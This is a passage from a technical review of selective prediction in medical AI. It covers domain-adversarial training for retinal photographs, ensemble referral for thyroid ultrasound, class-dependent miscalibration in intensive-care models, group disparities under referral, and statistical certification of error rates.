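The other repair, domain-adversarial training, changes the network itself. It has three parts. An encoder turns each photograph into a set of features, a classifier predicts disease from those features, and a source predictor tries to tell from the same features whether the photograph is American or Indian. The source predictor learns to do this as well as it can, while the encoder learns to make

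disease loss − λ × source loss

as small as possible. The losses measure the errors of the classifier and the source predictor, and λ sets the balance between them. The minus sign means that the encoder improves when the source predictor does worse, so training discourages features that reveal where a photograph came from. In the simulation above, the network would learn to ignore the second feature.

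Srivastava and colleagues trained the network on the labelled American photographs and 733 unlabelled Indian ones that were not in the test set. They chose the training settings using only American validation data. The table shows averages over referral rates, and every row uses the same transformer.

| Method | AUROC, India | Accuracy, India | AUROC, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.87 | 91.7% | 0.93 |
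| SimCLR pretraining | 0.83 | 90.4% | 0.94 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.87 | 93.0% | 0.94 |
| Importance weighting | 0.85 | 91.5% | 0.92 |
| Split referral | 0.96 | 94.4% | 0.93 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 0.98 | 96.0% | 0.90 |

Domain-adversarial training cut the average error rate on retained Indian photographs from 8.3% to 4.0%. Most of this improvement came from better ranking of photographs by uncertainty, since accuracy with no photographs referred rose only from 87.8% to 88.7%. The roughly 4-point gap in average accuracy between the two countries disappeared. Expected calibration error on the Indian photographs fell from 0.104 to 0.039.

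The method lowered average AUROC at the original hospitals from 0.93 to 0.90. The developer also has to collect photographs from each new clinic and retrain the network before the clinic can use it.

Matching the features is also risky when disease is more common in one place than in the other. If the features carried no information about which country an image came from, the network would have to call the same share of eyes diseased in both countries. The true shares here were about 19% and 41%, so it would make errors. The features evidently did not match that closely in this experiment, but the method does not guarantee a good compromise between matching and accuracy.

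Importance weighting has a similar aim but did not work at the standard settings. It gives more weight during training to American photographs that resemble Indian ones. If a source predictor gives a photograph a probability g of being Indian, the weight is g/(1 − g), so a photograph with g = 0.9 gets 81 times the weight of one with g = 0.1. When the collections are easy to tell apart, a few unusual American photographs get very large weights and the typical ones have little effect on training.

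Large networks are also known to be hard to train this way. With a learning rate ten times lower, which makes each training step smaller, importance weighting did much better on the Indian photographs but considerably worse on the American ones.

A clinic with some diagnosed photographs of its own can also use them to help choose a system's training settings, without training on them. Band and colleagues tried this with 733 labelled Indian photographs. The average AUROC over all referral rates rose from 0.80 to 0.86 for a single network with Monte Carlo dropout and by about 0.01 for the ordinary network, but fell from 0.89 to 0.84 for a single network with mean-field variational inference.

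### Chest X-rays, and later work

Srivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison on chest X-rays, training networks on images from Stanford and testing them on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The networks were trained to detect five conditions, including an area of collapsed lung and an enlarged heart. Each condition was present in 46–59% of the training images but 2–12% of the NIH test images. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, because a network cannot score well on it by classifying every patient as healthy.

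Averaged over conditions and referral rates, balanced accuracy on the shifted X-rays was 75% without a repair, 84% with split referral and 85% with domain-adversarial training. On clean X-rays it was about 96% with or without these repairs. Domain-adversarial training had closed the gap for the eye photographs, but here the repairs only reduced it from about 21 points to 12. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports differently for the two collections, so some of the remaining gap may reflect labelling differences that no change to the network could remove.

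The benefit also varied by condition and was largest for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces. Average AUROC for consolidation rose from 0.75 to 0.86 with split referral and to 0.84 with domain-adversarial training. For collapsed lung areas and enlarged hearts, ordinary referral had caused little harm, and other methods did slightly better than split referral or domain-adversarial training.

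No later study appears to have retested either repair on the American and Indian photographs, so the evidence for both still comes from one research group. A much larger retinal benchmark from November 2026, by Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, covers three diseases with 242,000 photographs from 32 collections. It is unrelated to the satellite-image study, which is also called *Beyond Accuracy*. Jebeli and colleagues pooled the collections instead of training in one country and testing in another, so their results do not show whether the reversal still occurs with newer networks.

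Their results do agree with the earlier finding that more elaborate uncertainty scores are not reliably better. Compared with ranking by the highest class probability, averaging predictions over 20 altered copies of each photograph nearly halved one network's error rate for glaucoma, averaged over all coverages. But it lowered another network's AUROC for macular degeneration from 0.88 to 0.81, before any cases were referred. Ensembles did not consistently beat simple confidence scores either. However, each ensemble combined five final layers on top of a single frozen network, so it can miss errors for which five separately trained networks would give different predictions.

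## Thyroid ultrasound: a threshold that sends most cases to the radiologist

Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Prediction Using Deep Ensembles for ROI-Based Thyroid Nodule Ultrasound Classification*, used disagreement among five neural networks to decide which ultrasound images of thyroid nodules to refer. When they tested the system on a second collection of images with its thresholds unchanged, it sent 84% of them to a radiologist. It cleared no cancers as benign, but almost a quarter of its biopsy recommendations were for benign nodules.

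Thyroid nodules are common lumps in the neck, and most are benign. Doctors use ultrasound to help decide which ones need fine-needle aspiration, a biopsy that draws out cells through a thin needle. The system can suggest no biopsy, recommend a biopsy, or leave the image to the radiologist.

### Agreement first, then probability

The development images came from TN5000, which *Malignancy-Aware Dual-Task Heatmap Decoupling for thyroid ultrasound nodule detection and classification* describes as a collection of 5,000 images from the Cancer Hospital of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences. In this collection, 71.5% of the nodules are malignant. Sadib and colleagues tested on each fifth of the images in turn. Each time, they used 3,000 of the other 4,000 images to train five networks with different random seeds, 400 to decide when to stop training, 200 to recalibrate the probabilities and 400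 to choose the thresholds.

The first threshold applies to mutual information, another name for the disagreement term in the previous section (total entropy minus the networks' average entropy). If the networks give one image malignancy probabilities of 0.93, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97, its mutual information is about 0.002. If they give another image 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, it is about 0.052. The researchers set the threshold so that a chosen share of the development images would pass. With a target of 80%, the threshold was between 0.007 and 0.011 in all five rounds, so the first image would pass and the second would go to the radiologist.

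The system then compares the predicted probability of malignancy for each image that passes with two thresholds. The lower threshold is the highest value at which at least 98% of the development images below it were benign, and the system suggests no biopsy for new images below it. The upper threshold is the lowest value at which at least 95% of the development images above it were malignant, and the system recommends a biopsy for new images above it. Images between the two thresholds go to the radiologist.

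The second step is necessary because all five networks can be equally unsure. If each gives a probability of 0.5, mutual information, which measures their disagreement, is zero and the image passes the first threshold. This weakness also makes disagreement a poor way to rank images by their risk of error. When Sadib and colleagues ranked the TN5000 images by mutual information, the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage was 4.5%, compared with 3.1% when they ranked them by the highest class probability. They kept mutual information as their main score because they had set out to study disagreement.

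On TN5000, the ensemble had an AUROC of 0.938 and an expected calibration error of 0.014. With the 80% target, the system sent 31.1% of images to the radiologist. It suggested no biopsy for 14 of the 3,574 malignant images. Only 443 images got that suggestion, so about one in 32 of them was malignant.

The probability thresholds were much less stable than the agreement threshold. Across the five rounds, the lower threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.38 and the upper from 0.55 to 0.92. The collection has so many cancers that few images have a very low malignancy probability. At the average rate, about 35 of the 400 threshold-setting images would get a no-biopsy suggestion. One malignant image among those 35 is enough to miss the 98% target, so a single unusual nodule can move the lower threshold a long way.

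### The second collection

For the external test, the researchers trained a final ensemble on TN5000, froze it along with its calibration and thresholds, and applied it to the 614 test images of TN3K, 38.4% of which show malignant nodules. According to *HFSUNet*, the full TN3K collection has 3,493 images from 2,421 patients, selected from more than 30,000 provided by collaborating hospitals. AUROC fell to 0.787 and expected calibration error rose to 0.190.

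The main external result uses a target of 50% for the agreement threshold, while the main internal result uses 80%. Comparing the two directly would exaggerate the rise in referrals, so the table also includes the external result at 80%.

| | TN5000, 80% target | TN3K, 80% target | TN3K, 50% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-biopsy suggestion | 443 (8.9%) | 6 (1.0%) | 6 (1.0%) |
| Biopsy recommendation | 3,000 (60.0%) | 221 (36.0%) | 94 (15.3%) |
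| Sent to radiologist | 1,557 (31.1%) | 387 (63.0%) | 514 (83.7%) |
| Biopsy recommendations that were right | 95.1% | 62.4% | 76.6% |
| Malignant images with no-biopsy suggestion | 14 of 3,574 | 0 of 236 | 0 of 236 |

With the move to TN3K, the share of images sent to the radiologist rose by about 31 percentage points at both targets. It doubled at the 80% target and rose from 53% to 84% at the 50% target. The 53% is an internal figure from an earlier version of the paper.

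Most of the extra referrals came from disagreement within the ensemble. Only 126 of the 614 images passed the agreement threshold, which was meant to pass half, and 26 of those were then referred because their probabilities were in the middle range. The ensemble disagreed more on unfamiliar images, whereas the American network was, if anything, more confident about Indian eyes. A clinic would notice the change in referrals within days, as it would have with the frozen eye-disease threshold.

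At the 80% target, referral raised the ensemble's accuracy on TN5000 from 88.8% for all images to 95.3% for the images it retained. On TN3K, accuracy fell from 66.8% to 63.4%, so the gap between the two datasets widened from 22 to 32 points. The 50% target raised accuracy on TN3K to 78%, but it left only 100 images to the software.

Making the agreement threshold stricter also hardly changed the share of biopsy recommendations that were right. With a target of 95%, which lets almost every development image pass, 119 of 154 biopsy recommendations on TN3K were right (77.3%), and 454 images went to the radiologist. With the stricter 50% target, the system found 47 fewer cancers and sent 60 more images to the radiologist.

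The 80% target did worse than both, probably because of the probability thresholds, which Sadib and colleagues chose separately for each target. When more images pass the agreement threshold, more errors pass too, so the upper probability threshold may have to rise to keep 95% of the recommendations on the development data correct. That would explain why the 90% target produced fewer biopsy recommendations than the 80% target (152 against 221), even though it let more images pass the agreement threshold.

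### How much of the drop comes from fewer cancers

As in the earlier glaucoma example, predictive value falls when the disease is rarer. In odds:

odds that a recommendation is right = (malignant images / benign images) × (share of malignant images recommended / share of benign images recommended)

On TN5000, with the 80% target, the system recommended a biopsy for 79.8% of malignant images and 10.4% of benign ones, a ratio of 7.69 before rounding. There were 2.51 malignant images for every benign one, so the odds that an image recommended for biopsy was malignant were 2.51 × 7.69, or 19.3, which is a predictive value of 95.1%. TN3K has 236 malignant and 378 benign images, a ratio of 0.62. If the system had recommended a biopsy for the same percentages of malignant and benign images there, the odds would have been 4.8 and the predictive value 82.8%.

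| | TN5000 | Expected on TN3K from frequency alone | Observed on TN3K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% target | 95.1% | 82.8% | 62.4% |
| 50% target | 95% (development target) | 82.6% | 76.6% |

At the 80% target, about 12 of the 33 points were lost because cancer was less common. The other 20 or so were lost because the software was worse at telling malignant nodules from benign ones. It recommended a biopsy for only 58% of malignant images and for 22% of benign ones.

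At the 50% target, frequency accounts for about two-thirds of the shortfall from 95%, and chance could account for the rest. Of 94 recommendations, 72 (76.6%) were correct. Wilson's formula, a standard method for small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 84%, which includes the 82.6% expected from frequency alone but not the 95% target. If the system did better than its target on TN5000, the expected value on TN3K would also be higher, and chance would be a less convincing explanation.

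The proportion of nodules that are malignant is far lower in ordinary clinics than in either collection. Sadib and colleagues calculated that if 5% of nodules were malignant, only 29% of the biopsy recommendations would be right at the 80% target, even with the error rates from TN5000.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, isolated this effect in 30 medical imaging tasks. They trained each network once and changed only the mix of diagnoses in its test images, making the most common diagnosis up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration worsened as the mix moved away from that of the development data, and decision thresholds tuned on that data were no longer the best ones. Temperature scaling did not solve the problem because it cannot correct for a change in how common each diagnosis is. Adding a separate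 constant for each diagnosis, fitted using the expected frequencies, kept calibration error close to zero.

For TN3K, such a correction would divide the odds of malignancy by about four. A probability of 0.95 would become 0.83, and 0.07 would become 0.02. The software would then recommend fewer biopsies and might clear more benign nodules. But a change in the frequency of malignancy would not by itself have lowered the AUROC from 0.938 to 0.787, so the correction could solve only part of the problem.

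### Harder images or unfamiliar ones

TN3K's images might simply be harder to classify. In *Prototype-Enhanced Multi-View Learning for Thyroid Nodule Ultrasound Classification*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used five methods to train networks on each collection, then tested them on held-out images from the same collection. The networks were 85–87% accurate on TN5000 and 78–82% accurate on TN3K, where the test images were the same 614 that Sadib and colleagues used.

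So even networks trained on TN3K were 4 to 8 points less accurate there. Some of that drop may come from training on 2,303 images instead of 3,500. The frozen ensemble lost 22 points, and its accuracy of 66.8% is not much better than the 61.6% it would get by calling every nodule benign. Most of its loss therefore seems to come from the move between collections.

The networks may have responded partly to differences in cropping between TN5000 and TN3K, as well as to different scanners and patients. TN5000 marks each nodule with a box and TN3K with an outline, and the researchers cropped the images accordingly.

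### Whether this is a safe way to fail

Sending uncertain images to a radiologist protects patients from one serious error, suggesting no biopsy for a cancer. The system made this error on none of the 236 malignant images in TN3K, so the true rate of such errors is probably below 1.6%. But referring every image would also have avoided this error, and the system came close to doing that on TN3K. It cleared only 6 of 378 benign nodules there, compared with 30% on TN5000.

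The protection also does not extend to biopsy recommendations. At the 50% target, a clinic that followed the software would have sent 22 people with benign nodules for a needle biopsy. Unnecessary biopsies do less harm than missed cancers, but avoiding them is one of the main reasons to use such software.

Radiologists also have more images to review. A clinic that planned for 53 reviews per 100 images would have to find time for 84. The software saves even less time than this suggests, because someone must first mark the nodule on every image. Whether the extra reviews help patients depends on how accurately radiologists read the referred images, and the study has no radiologist readings of them. At the 50% target, those images include 164 of the 236 cancers.

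*TAM-Chain* (Pham Ngoc, 2026) describes a system for the next step in diagnosis, examining thyroid cells from a biopsy. The system views the cells at up to three magnifications in turn. It gives a diagnosis as soon as the entropy at one magnification is below a fixed threshold, and refers the case if none is. Its referral rate also rose on new patients, from 44.7% of 235 internal cases to 66.8% of 1,015 external ones. Its macro F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value for each diagnosis and averages the results, still fell from 0.974 to 0.703.

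Pham Ngoc describes the extra referrals as a safeguard. But a single overconfident reading at any magnification is enough to prevent a case from being referred. In the ultrasound system, one network's output differing from the others can be enough to refer an image, which makes the system more cautious and more expensive to run.

High referral rates also make it harder to tell whether the remaining decisions are sound. The six no-biopsy suggestions on TN3K were all correct, but the 95% interval for the share of cancers among such images runs from 0% to 46%. Six images picked at random would all have been benign about 5% of the time. The interval may also be too narrow, because TN3K has about 1.4 images per patient and two images of the same nodule are not independent evidence.

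Narrowing the confidence interval for the biopsy recommendations to 5 percentage points either side would take about 275 recommendations. A clinic would need about 460 images to collect that many if the software recommended a biopsy for 60% of images, as it did on TN5000, or about 1,800 images at the 15% rate on TN3K. To show with 95% confidence that at least 98% of the no-biopsy suggestions were correct, the clinic would need about 150 of those suggestions without an error. At six per 614 images, it would have to collect roughly 15,000 images with confirmed diagnoses.

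## Intensive care: average figures that hide failure on rare conditions

Referral can also fail when the test patients come from the same hospital as the training patients. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) found this in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, using models that predict 25 conditions in intensive care patients, including heart failure, pneumonia and stroke. They used MIMIC, a public collection of records and chest X-rays from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. No patient was in both the training and the test set, but both sets came from MIMIC, so a change of hospital, scanner or population can't explain the results.

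### Rare conditions did worse after referral

The best-known model in the study, MedFuse, combines two networks, one for the series of measurements in a patient's record and one for a chest X-ray. A final layer merges their outputs and gives a separate probability for each condition. The researchers used entropy as the confidence score and evaluated each condition separately. They also tested DrFuse and MeTra, two newer ways of combining the same data, and models that used only the records or only the X-ray.

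They measured performance by AUROC and by AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. AUPRC averages the positive predictive value over all levels of sensitivity. A model that guesses at random gets an AUPRC about equal to the share of patients who have the condition. The table gives averages over the 25 conditions. "With referral" means the average over the whole referral curve, and calibration error is ECE in percentage points.

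| Model | AUROC, nothing referred | AUROC, with referral | AUPRC, nothing referred | AUPRC, with referral | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.681 | 0.625 | 0.371 | 0.292 | 1.4 |
| X-ray only | 0.654 | 0.643 | 0.350 | 0.342 | 9.4 |
| MedFuse | 0.739 | 0.705 | 0.449 | 0.396 | 2.1 |
| DrFuse | 0.726 | 0.677 | 0.418 | 0.352 | 2.5 |
| MeTra | 0.707 | 0.661 | 0.399 | 0.333 | 2.3 |

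Both measures fell for every model. Calibration error did not predict these drops. The X-ray model lost the least from referral, although its calibration error was by far the largest, and the records model lost the most with the smallest error.

The averages also hide a split between common and rare conditions. For MedFuse, referral raised the AUROC of all nine conditions present in more than 23% of the training patients, but lowered it for 15 of the 16 rarer ones. The AUROC for heart failure, present in 31% of patients, rose from 0.792 to 0.842. For acute cerebrovascular disease, which includes stroke and was present in 8%, the AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.560 and the AUPRC from 0.432 to 0.075. Yet the calibration error for acute cerebrovascular disease was below 1 point, while heart failure had the highest of all 25 conditions, at 4.5 points.

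The only rare condition for which detection did not get worse was conduction disorders (faults in the heart's electrical system). The X-ray model detected these much better than the records model (AUROC 0.814 against 0.627), perhaps because pacemakers are visible on X-rays.

### A condition present in one patient in twenty

Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the failures to class-dependent miscalibration, in which a model's confidence is roughly right for patients without a condition but badly wrong for patients with it. They found that MedFuse's calibration error averaged 49 points among patients with the condition and 9 points among those without it.

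A small overall error can hide such a difference. Suppose, for example, that 50 of 1,000 patients have a condition and a model gives three different probabilities.

| Stated probability of the condition | Patients | With the condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 900 | 18 | 882 |
| 25% | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 |

The model predicts the condition only for the 20 patients in the last row, so it misses 38 of the 50 sick patients. It labels 18 of those 38 healthy with 98% confidence and the other 20 healthy with 75% confidence. Confidence and accuracy differ by an average of 75 percentage points among the 50 sick patients and 4 points among the 950 healthy ones.

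But in every row of the table, the stated probability equals the share of patients who have the condition, so the overall calibration error is zero. For example, of the 900 patients with a stated probability of 2%, 2% have the condition.

A large error among sick patients therefore doesn't show that the probabilities are wrong. It also occurs when a condition is rare and a well-calibrated model can't separate the sick from the healthy, because the calculation groups patients by a diagnosis that the model did not have. If a model is perfectly calibrated and no errors cancel within a bin, then

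share of patients who are sick × error among the sick = share who are healthy × error among the healthy

Both sides equal the average of p(1 − p) over all patients, where p is the stated probability. For heart attacks, MedFuse's figures make the two sides nearly equal. About 8.6% of patients had a heart attack, and the error was 86.9 points among them and 8.05 among the rest, which gives 7.5 on the left and 7.4 on the right. The main problem for this condition seems to be weak detection, not wrong probabilities.

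Conditions with a higher calibration error among sick patients also had worse results after referral, for all three combined models. The researchers treat this error as an early warning that referral will fail. It may be a useful warning, but rarity and weak detection could cause both the error and the worse results.

### What a falling AUROC means for patients

Suppose the software in the example refers the 100 patients it is least certain about, who are all the patients in the last two rows. Accuracy among the retained patients rises from 95.4% to 98%, but the AUROC falls from 0.79 to 0.50 because all 900 remaining patients have the same score. The model now misses 18 sick patients instead of 38, and the other 32 sick patients see a clinician.

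So the AUROC can fall sharply even when referral does roughly what it should. AUPRC falls for a similar reason, since the share of sick patients drops from 5% to 2% among those retained. Pugnana and Ruggieri found the same effect in loan data, where 6.7% of cases were positive. Keeping the most confident 75% of cases instead of 99% lowered the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.738. When they instead withheld cases with scores in a band chosen to improve the AUROC, the AUROC rose from 0.868 to 0.904. Across their datasets, however, the methods designed for AUROC were less accurate on the cases they kept.

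Some of the decline in intensive care is probably of this kind. The averages include very high referral rates, at which few patients with a rare condition remain, and Lechuga López and colleagues note that both measures collapse there. They don't report accuracy or the number of sick patients among the retained cases, so it is unclear from their results how many patients referral would have harmed or helped. But the results show that the models were poor at finding the sick patients who remained, and no clinician would have been looking for them.

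### Two attempted cures

Temperature scaling changed almost nothing. MedFuse's AUROC with referral stayed at 0.705, its AUPRC rose from 0.396 to 0.398, and its calibration error fell from 2.1 to 2.0 points. This is unsurprising because, with two possible outcomes, the method cannot change the order in which the software refers patients.

The other method gives errors on patients with a rare condition more weight during training. It raised MedFuse's AUROC with referral from 0.705 to 0.764 and its AUPRC from 0.396 to 0.532. For acute cerebrovascular disease, the AUROC rose from 0.560 to 0.872. With DrFuse and MeTra, the method only stopped referral from lowering the AUROC, which was about the same with referral as without.

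The researchers describe the gains as small, dependent on the condition and rarely statistically significant. That description seems too harsh for MedFuse's average AUPRC, which rose by a third.

Average calibration error rose from 2.1 to 4.9 points, although the error among patients with the condition fell from 49 to 8. A version of the measure that puts equal numbers of patients in each bin rose from 2.9 to 20.3 points.

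The earlier example helps explain how calibration can worsen while the AUROC with referral improves. Giving each sick patient 19 times the weight of a healthy one would balance the two groups. In the ideal case, training would then multiply the predicted odds of disease by 19, so predicted probabilities of 2%, 25% and 60% would become 28%, 86% and 97%. The calibration error would rise from zero to 29 points. Patients would stay in the same order by probability, so the AUROC without referral would not change (MedFuse's hardly did, going from 0.739 to 0.742).

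The model's least certain predictions are now those for the 900 patients in the first row, and it confidently predicts disease for the 100 in the other two rows. If the software again refers 100 patients, they all come from the first row, and the AUROC among the retained patients is 0.80 instead of 0.50.

Patients benefit much less than this suggests. The model still classifies about 16 sick patients as healthy, down from 18. It also flags 100 patients as diseased, 68 of them wrongly, and refers another 100, of whom only about two are sick. If flagged patients also see a clinician, referral doubles the clinician's workload to find about two more sick patients.

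Overall ECE is therefore a poor safety check for referral. A hospital that chose the system with the lowest ECE would have picked the records-only model over the reweighted MedFuse, even though the records-only model had a lower AUROC with referral (0.625 against 0.764). AUROC with referral is not sufficient either, as the reweighted example shows. A hospital would learn more by counting, for each condition, how many sick patients the software classifies as healthy without referring them, and how many patients clinicians have to see.

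### Differences between groups of patients

Averages can also hide failure on other groups, including patients who lack a visible sign that the model relies on. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), a Stanford study, examined groups defined by both the correct answer and a feature that a model might use as a shortcut. Its medical example was detecting pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, in a set of 156,848 chest X-rays. Doctors often drain the fluid through a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for tubes and other devices and then do badly on patients who have fluid but no device. These patients matter most because they may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

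The researchers tested referral on these X-rays and on four collections of photographs or text. It raised average accuracy on all five, but the group with the lowest starting accuracy gained less or became less accurate. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, withholding half of the system's answers raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the weakest group and from 77% to 95% in the second weakest. The odds multiplier was therefore about 1.6 in the weakest group and 5.7 in the second weakest, and the difference in accuracy between them grew from 12 to 20 points. In a task of identifying celebrities' hair colour from photographs, accuracy in the weakest group fell as the system withheld more answers.

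Because the groups started with unequal accuracy, some difference between them would remain after referral anyway. To see whether referral added to it, the researchers compared each system with an imaginary one that kept the same number of correct predictions and the same number of wrong ones, but chose them at random, regardless of group. The imaginary system would have the same odds multiplier in every group. The real systems did considerably worse than the imaginary ones on the weakest group.

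They also proved that a real system can never do better than the imaginary one on the weaker group when the two groups' margins (confidence, counted as negative when the prediction is wrong) follow bell curves of the same width. The same holds for other curves if both groups' curves have the same shape and the logarithm of their density is concave. The margins for the chest X-rays roughly fitted this description.

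### Why accuracy rises in one group and falls in another

Margins also explain the theorem mentioned earlier, that referral raises accuracy where a model is usually right and lowers it where it is usually wrong. Let F(m) be the share of a group's predictions with a margin below m. At a confidence threshold τ,

odds of being correct among retained cases = (1 − F(τ)) / F(−τ)

The numerator measures the correct predictions above the confidence threshold, and the denominator measures the errors above it. Raising the threshold excludes more of both, and accuracy on the remaining predictions rises if it excludes a larger share of the errors than of the correct predictions.

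The theorem applies to symmetric curves that are "left-log-concave", meaning the logarithm of F is concave up to the mean. In such a curve, each equal step further into a tail removes at least as large a share of what remains as the step before. If the model is right more than half the time, the centre of the curve is on the correct side of zero, so the threshold cuts the error tail further from the centre than the correct tail. It therefore removes a larger share of the errors than of the correct answers, and accuracy rises. If the model is wrong more than half the time, the reverse happens and accuracy falls.

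Real curves are not always symmetric. On the chest X-rays, the network was right more than half the time in the weakest group, but the curve had a longer tail on the error side. As referrals increased, accuracy in that group rose and then fell, much as accuracy did on the photographs from India.

The Stanford researchers had more success with a training method that concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest average loss. This made accuracy without referral more similar across groups, and referral then helped the weakest group in all five collections. Small differences remained on the chest X-rays. The method also requires the developer to identify the relevant groups in advance and know which group each training patient belongs to.

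### Unequal access to the model's answer

The software can also refer some groups more often than others. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, argue that withholding uncertain predictions can itself be discriminatory. A model is often less certain about people from groups with little training data. If it withholds those predictions, members of these groups more often get an unaided human decision, which may take longer and depend more on who makes it.

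Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Reducing errors could be such an aim, but the organisation would need evidence that withholding predictions reduces errors and that less discriminatory options would not be enough. Sargeant and colleagues suggest recalibrating the model, setting separate thresholds for different groups, or showing the prediction with a warning. They think the legal case against an organisation is stronger when the uncertainty comes from a calibration fault it could have corrected.

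Their two case studies are loans and the risk of reoffending, where the human reviewer knows no more about the future outcome than the model does. In medicine, a clinician can examine the patient or order another test, so patients may be better off being referred. The patients at a disadvantage are then those the model gets wrong with high confidence, because the software does not refer them. A hospital that compared only referral rates could miss this, since a low rate might mean either that the model works well for a group or that it makes confident errors.

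### When a weak group becomes a larger share of patients

An accuracy gap between hospitals can also arise because a model is less accurate on one group of patients. In an earlier example, the gap came from a larger share of sick patients. Suppose a model performs as follows on every 100 patients from each of two groups.

| Per 100 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before referral | 92 | 68 |
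| Retained | 80 | 60 |
| Retained and correct | 78 | 42 |
| Retained accuracy | 97.5% | 70% |

At the development hospital, 90% of patients belong to group A and retained accuracy is 95.4%, which looks safe. At a second hospital, the groups are equal in size and retained accuracy is 85.7%, even though the model performs the same within each group.

Referral does not close this gap, which is 9.6 points before referral and 9.7 after. It multiplies the odds of a correct prediction by 3.4 in group A but only 1.1 in group B, so the patients who cause the gap benefit least. The referral rate rises from 22% to 30%, which might alert the second hospital. If the model's confidence were as high for group B as for group A, the rate would stay the same, and even more of group B's errors could remain among the retained cases.

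The second hospital could predict its retained accuracy before using the software, without diagnosing anyone:

retained accuracy = sum over groups of (share of patients × coverage × retained accuracy in the group) / sum over groups of (share of patients × coverage)

To make this prediction, the hospital needs the developer's results for each group and the share of its own patients in each group. The prediction also depends on patients within each group resembling those at the development hospital. It would not work for patients with fluid around the lungs but no chest tube, because the hospital can't know how many of these patients it has until someone diagnoses them.

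## Thresholds with statistical guarantees, and alarms for unfamiliar patients

Sourav and colleagues aimed for 95% accuracy among retained eye photographs and got 94.7% on new images from the same hospitals. A threshold chosen on a few hundred cases can easily miss its target by more than 0.3 percentage points. Statistical methods can give a developer an upper limit on the error rate among retained cases, but the limit applies only to patients who resemble the ones used to calculate it. Some systems therefore add an alarm that withholds predictions for patients unlike those in the training data.

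### Certifying an error rate

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to choose a threshold with a guaranteed error rate for a network that has already been trained. The developer needs calibration cases, which have known diagnoses and played no part in training. Suppose a threshold retains m of these cases and the model is wrong on k of them. The true error rate among retained cases could be higher than k/m, because the sample may have been a lucky one. The method finds the limit b by solving

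Σ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ, summing over j from 0 to k

The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate is b. If δ is 0.05, the developer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is no higher than b.

If the model makes no errors, the sum reduces to (1 − b)ᵐ. Since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047, 29 retained cases without an error are enough to certify an error rate of 10%. In the worked example at the start, the model was wrong on 40 of 800 retained cases, an observed error rate of 5%, but this result certifies a rate of about 6.5%. To certify 5%, the model could make at most 29 errors in the 800 cases.

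Geifman and El-Yaniv search for the best threshold by repeatedly halving the range of candidates, and they divide δ by the number of attempts. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, using about 5,000 images for calibration and a δ of 0.001. The network was wrong on about 6.5% of images when it classified all of them. With a target error rate of 1%, it classified 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those.

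However, the proof assumes that the developer fixed each threshold in advance, while the search picks the second threshold after seeing how many errors the first one allowed. A newer procedure called Learn-then-Test avoids this problem. The developer lists the thresholds from strictest to loosest before looking at the calibration results, tests them in that order, and stops at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can be certified only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test, which has a probability of at most δ.

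### How many cases a certificate takes

A guarantee is of little use if developers rarely have enough data to obtain one. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how often a certification attempt will succeed. Suppose the true error rate is 5% and the developer wants to certify, with 95% confidence, that it is at most 10%. Testing 29 cases would be enough if all were correct, but the chance of that is only 23%. For an 80% chance of success, the developer needs 179 retained cases.

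If fifty groups of patients each need a certificate, and all fifty certificates must hold at once, the requirement rises to 450 cases per group. If the true error rate is 9% instead of 5%, the requirement rises to 13,407 cases per group. The margin between the true error rate and the target therefore affects the number of cases needed much more than the number of groups does.

Priye and colleagues also tried this on a network that sorts skin lesions into seven classes with 86% accuracy. With a target of 90% retained accuracy, the network could decide 52% of cases on average under one overall certificate and 46% under seven separate ones. With a target of 80%, it could decide 100% under the overall certificate and 72% under the separate ones. Separate certificates would help with the problem in the intensive care study, where good averages hid failures on rare conditions, but rare conditions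 have the fewest calibration cases.

### Where the proof needs similar patients

Let P be the population that the calibration patients come from, and P_g the part of it whose confidence scores pass the threshold. The retained calibration cases are a random sample from P_g, so the number of errors among them follows a binomial distribution whose probability parameter is the error rate in P_g. The proof then equates this error rate with the error rate in future use, and this is the step that relies on future patients being similar to the calibration patients.

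That is correct if future patients also come from P. If they come from a different population Q, the error rate that matters is the one in Q_g, and the calibration cases do not limit it without further assumptions.

Sourav and colleagues chose their threshold for the eye photographs on validation images, so their 656 internal test images could have served as a fresh calibration sample. About 577 of them passed the threshold, with about 31 errors. That would have been enough to certify an error rate of at most roughly 7%. On RFMiD, the same threshold gave an error rate of 33.5%. The guarantee would have applied to the Bangladeshi hospitals but not to the clinic that supplied RFMiD.

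### Sets of possible diagnoses

Conformal prediction is a related method that gives each patient a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single diagnosis. In a common version, each calibration case gets a score equal to one minus the model's probability for the true diagnosis. With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. A new patient's set includes every diagnosis with a score at or below the cutoff. The software can decide the cases with only one diagnosis in the set and refer the others.

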